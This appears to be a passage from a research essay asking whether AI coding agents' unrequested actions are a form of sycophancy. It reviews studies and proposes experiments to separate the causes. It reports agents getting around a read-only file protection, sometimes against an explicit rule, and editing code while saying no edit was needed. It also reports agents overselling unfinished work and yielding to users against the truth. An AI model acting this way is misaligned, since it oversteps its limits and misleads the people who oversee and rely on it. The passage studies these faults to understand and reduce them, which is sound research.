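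A separate judge can also work as a filter. In *Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale*, Maddila, Tait and colleagues (2025) at Meta placed an LLM judge between the automatic tests and the human reviewer. Of the labelled patches that the judge marked as poor, engineers had also labelled 86.7% as poor. The other 13.3% were acceptable fixes that the judge would have blocked. This judge assessed whether a fix was acceptable in general, and a judge of scope alone might do better or worse.

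Asking the user is the only one of the three designs that can supply information missing from the request. If a question takes the user one minute to answer and an unwanted addition takes ten minutes to review and undo, making the addition without asking saves time on average only when the user is more than 90% likely to want it. An offer in the closing message is less disruptive than a question partway through, because the requested work is already finished. But an agent can also use questions to avoid work, as Cursor's Composer did.

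No published experiment appears to have trained the same agent under all three designs, but they could be combined. Tests would first reject patches that leave the date wrong. A scope judge would then rank the remaining patches, without penalizing offers to do more. Preference judgments would decide only between correct outputs that stayed equally well within the request. A rater's preference for fuller work could then favour a useful offer or more careful checking, but it could also favour a longer message that says nothing new.

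## Whether overeagerness is a form of sycophancy

Sycophancy is the best-known fault that researchers trace to training on human approval. If overeagerness is a form of it, methods that reduce sycophancy might also help stop agents from doing more than users ask. Whether overeagerness qualifies depends on how one defines sycophancy and on why agents overstep, and nobody has established why they do.

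### Narrow and broad definitions

In the narrow sense, a sycophantic model agrees with users or flatters them against the truth. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a user who believes 18 − 12 is 5 and a model that repeats the wrong answer. If the model also praises the user, that is a separate behaviour.

 Output B, the larger fix to the export function, involves neither, since the agent endorses no false belief and compliments nobody.

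*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) uses "sycophancy" in the broad sense, for a model that "seeks human approval in unwanted ways". This follows the researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose 2021 description appears in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026). Cotra's sycophants do "whatever it takes to make you short-term happy", or follow instructions to the letter regardless of the later consequences. Output B would be sycophantic in this sense if the agent had learned to add things because additions win approval, and the user was worse off for it, but nobody can tell that from the patch alone.

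Most research has used narrower definitions. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and sorted the behaviours by whether the model was responding to the user's positions or to the user as a person. Forty-four of the papers covered open agreement with a user's factual or logical error. None of their categories covers unrequested actions. The team also surveyed 106 experts, nearly all of whom considered sycophancy a significant problem, but they disagreed about which behaviours count. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) likewise describes ways an answer can shift toward the user, such as building on a false premise.

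### Approval and agreement in preference data

Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants of the time, then looked for a cause in the preference judgments that Bai and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 labelled 15,000 pairs of responses for 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more assertive. A regression on those labels correctly predicted 71.3% of the human choices that weren't used to fit it. No single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also raised a response's chance of being chosen.

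The team then tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction, with no explanation, 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, although the sycophantic reply still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The 95% figure is therefore probably due to the model favoring fuller answers as well as agreement. The sycophantic replies were also the best of 4,096 attempts, while people had written the bare corrections.

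Some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But the model was already sycophantic when that stage began, so earlier training must have contributed.

Later work has confirmed that the behaviour is common. Cheng and Jurafsky (2025) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did. But the evidence that human preferences cause it is weaker than it once looked. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, distinguished appropriate from inappropriate agreement. In the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues used, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

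These gaps were often largest where the user was right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more validating response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less validating one. Training can magnify a small preference, so raters' approval may still be an important cause of sycophancy. But its influence on agreement seems too uneven to assume that it also explains overeagerness.

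### The case for a link

Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) make the most direct argument in *Your Wish Is My Commit*. They reason that a coding agent is the same model that people chat with, so a tendency to please users should carry over into its edits. To test this, they had a simulated developer ask agents ten times in a row to refactor a program (improve its structure without changing what it does). The developer never said what to change or why. The 60 Java programs were already fairly clean, and most of the measurable improvement came in the first turn.

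The agents usually edited the code anyway, leaving it alone in only 454 of 3,000 turns across five models. On the smaller programs, the models changed on average between 8 and 31 times the original amount of code before they first stopped. Jiang and colleagues also report that agents often edited code while saying that no edit was needed. On the larger programs, Claude Opus 4.8 made an edit in 71.7% of the turns in which it said this. That figure is doubtful because the team identified these statements by keyword search. When the team measured the search's precision, it counted flagged turns with an edit as false alarms, but in the results it counted such turns as contradictions.

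This is good evidence that agents comply too readily, but the user had asked for every round of edits. It fits the part of Cotra's description about following instructions to the letter, whereas an agent that adds validation to a date fix has gone beyond its instructions. Jiang and colleagues also didn't study training, and their explanation of the cause comes from research on chatbots.

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, names reinforcement learning as a primary cause of sycophancy in agents, because an agent can learn that conforming to the user's view reliably earns reward. Such an agent might plan around a user's mistaken assumption instead of correcting it. Agents may also face more pressure to conform than chatbots do. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that how far six models gave way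 to users depended on the number of turns, the kind of feedback and the chances to reconsider. But both papers are about yielding to the user's views, not about doing unrequested work.

Another argument is that both faults come from exploiting what graders fail to check. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes agents that oversell unfinished work, which it calls "apparent-success-seeking". Its author thinks overeagerness is related or has a similar cause, and mainly blames the way developers grade hard-to-check tasks. The evidence is mostly one researcher's experience with two Claude models on unusually difficult tasks. In this account the grader could be another AI or a script, so the behaviour needn't come from human approval.

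Sycophancy and overeagerness can also both be mistaken for helpfulness. According to *Institutional AI* (2026), sycophancy "hides inside helpfulness", because agreeable answers do well on the usual measures of helpfulness. Unrequested actions can go unnoticed in a similar way. Qu and colleagues point out in *SNARE* that standard coding benchmarks count a run as a success even if the agent also did things outside the request. This helps explain why developers miss both faults, but it doesn't show that the faults have the same cause.

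### The case against

Overeager agents sometimes defy the user rather than defer to them. In one of Lim and Neo's continuation audits, agents found that a file they needed to edit was read-only. Each of the three models tried to get around the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. When the project's instructions explicitly prohibited this, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer tried, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 sessions. In one of them, it called the rule "a hard constraint" and concluded that it had to work around it. In the logs of real users that Tang and colleagues studied, the most common complaint was that the agent had broken a rule the developer had stated.

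However, two of the three models obeyed the rule once they had it. In a pilot by Qu and colleagues, one model likewise stopped overstepping when it was told what the user had authorized. Much of the overstepping in these tests therefore happened when the user hadn't stated a limit, and the agent could have been guessing what the user would like.

Training rewards agents for what pleased past raters, whose priorities may have differed from the current user's. If those raters saw a finished task but didn't notice that the agent had unlocked a protected file, their approval could have taught the agent to ignore limits. An agent's defiance of its user is therefore strong evidence that it isn't being sycophantic toward that user, but only weak evidence that rater approval didn't cause the behavior.

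Pressure to finish tasks could make a model overeager even if nobody approved of the extra work. Moonshot explains Kimi K3's behaviour this way. Lim and Neo call that explanation speculation, but Moonshot is firmer in its launch announcement, published under its model brand, Kimi (2026). It writes that K3's training emphasized long, challenging tasks and that "as a result" the model may make unexpected decisions when it meets minor problems or unclear instructions. It offers no experiment to support this.

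The explanation is plausible, because an agent that earns reward only by finishing may earn nothing by stopping to ask permission, and that reward could come entirely from automatic tests. Moonshot advises developers to write explicit limits into the agent's instructions. In Lim and Neo's test, such limits greatly reduced K3's circumvention but didn't end it.

### ProactBench's eight models

In ProactBench, Harfi and colleagues tested whether giving useful unrequested advice, the kind people preferred in their preference study, was just the reverse of sycophancy. They sorted 1,079 failed replies from only eight models and found that 44% were generic closings, such as a cheerful farewell. They then compared each model's share of such closings with its score for proactive advice at the end of a task. The correlation was −0.23 (95% interval −0.88 to 0.56), which was not significant.

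Eight models are too few to settle much, because a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.71 in either direction to reach statistical significance. If the true correlation were −0.6, a study of this size would detect it only about a third of the time. A reliable test for a correlation of 0.5 would need about 29 models, and more if several came from the same company and shared training methods.

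The measure is also a poor one for this question, because a model can have a low share of empty closings if it fails in some other way. Most of the failures by GPT-5.5, the best model on this part of the benchmark, involved repeating finished work, and the same was true of two of the weakest models. A bland farewell isn't clearly sycophantic either. The models could also only give advice, so they couldn't overstep by changing a file.

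### Tests that could separate the explanations

Three kinds of experiment would help to distinguish the possible causes:

| Experiment | If agents learned to seek people's approval | If agents learned to finish at any cost | If agents learned to look successful to a grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent that a person will review the work | More additions that the reviewer will see | No change | More additions only if the agent treats the reviewer as its grader |
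| Tell the agent what the user likes | Additions follow the user's tastes | Little change | Additions follow the grader's tastes |
| Train the model against sycophancy | Overeagerness probably falls | No change | No clear prediction |

For the review experiment, researchers could give an agent the same date fix many times, telling it in some runs that a developer will review the result and in others that only automatic tests will. Detecting a rise in overstepping from 20% to 30% would take about 290 runs of each kind. The researchers should also vary whether the developer will read every changed line or only the closing message, because an agent that expects close review might become more careful. According to the Redwood Research post, agents made excuses when an AI reviewer pointed out missing work but responded much more readily to a hint from a human user, which suggests agents can be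 sensitive to who is asking. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret, because training on approval could have left the agent with a fixed habit of adding things regardless of who reviews its work.

Researchers could test the influence of a developer's tastes by attaching a short profile to the request, describing someone who loves thorough validation or someone who prefers tiny patches. In conversation, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models. Conversations from a different persona also raised it, so the coding experiment would need mismatched profiles as a control.

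An agent that adds validation for the developer who loves it may have understood what that person wants. A better test is a case where the user's tastes conflict with their interests. Suppose the project's files show that the validation would reject dates that existing exports rely on. An agent that still added it for the first developer, but not for the other, would be pleasing the user while harming their interests. If it added validation equally often for both, the behaviour would be hard to call sycophancy toward either.

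Training against sycophancy is the most direct test, but its results could mislead whether or not overeagerness fell. If it fell, the model might just have become more cautious, so researchers would also have to check whether it had stopped finishing required work. If it stayed the same or rose, approval could still be the cause. An agent that no longer gained from agreeing might gain from adding features instead, through the bias substitution that Lamparth and colleagues describe. Even agreement and praise seem to be separable inside a model, so training against one kind of sycophancy may not affect the others.

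It may be more informative to train a model to be sycophantic and see whether it also becomes overeager. Researchers could adapt a design from Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who trained a 3-billion-parameter model with AI judges whose scoring rules either emphasized or suppressed values such as supportiveness. After 1,000 steps, the rules that emphasized these values had produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement. The team had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

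Researchers could use the same paired rules with a coding agent and count out-of-scope actions on new tasks. If the more sycophantic copy also overstepped more while completing as many tasks, that would be fairly strong evidence of a link. They should also train a copy on long tasks with automatic tests as the only reward. If that copy overstepped as often as the others, approval wouldn't be needed to explain the behaviour.
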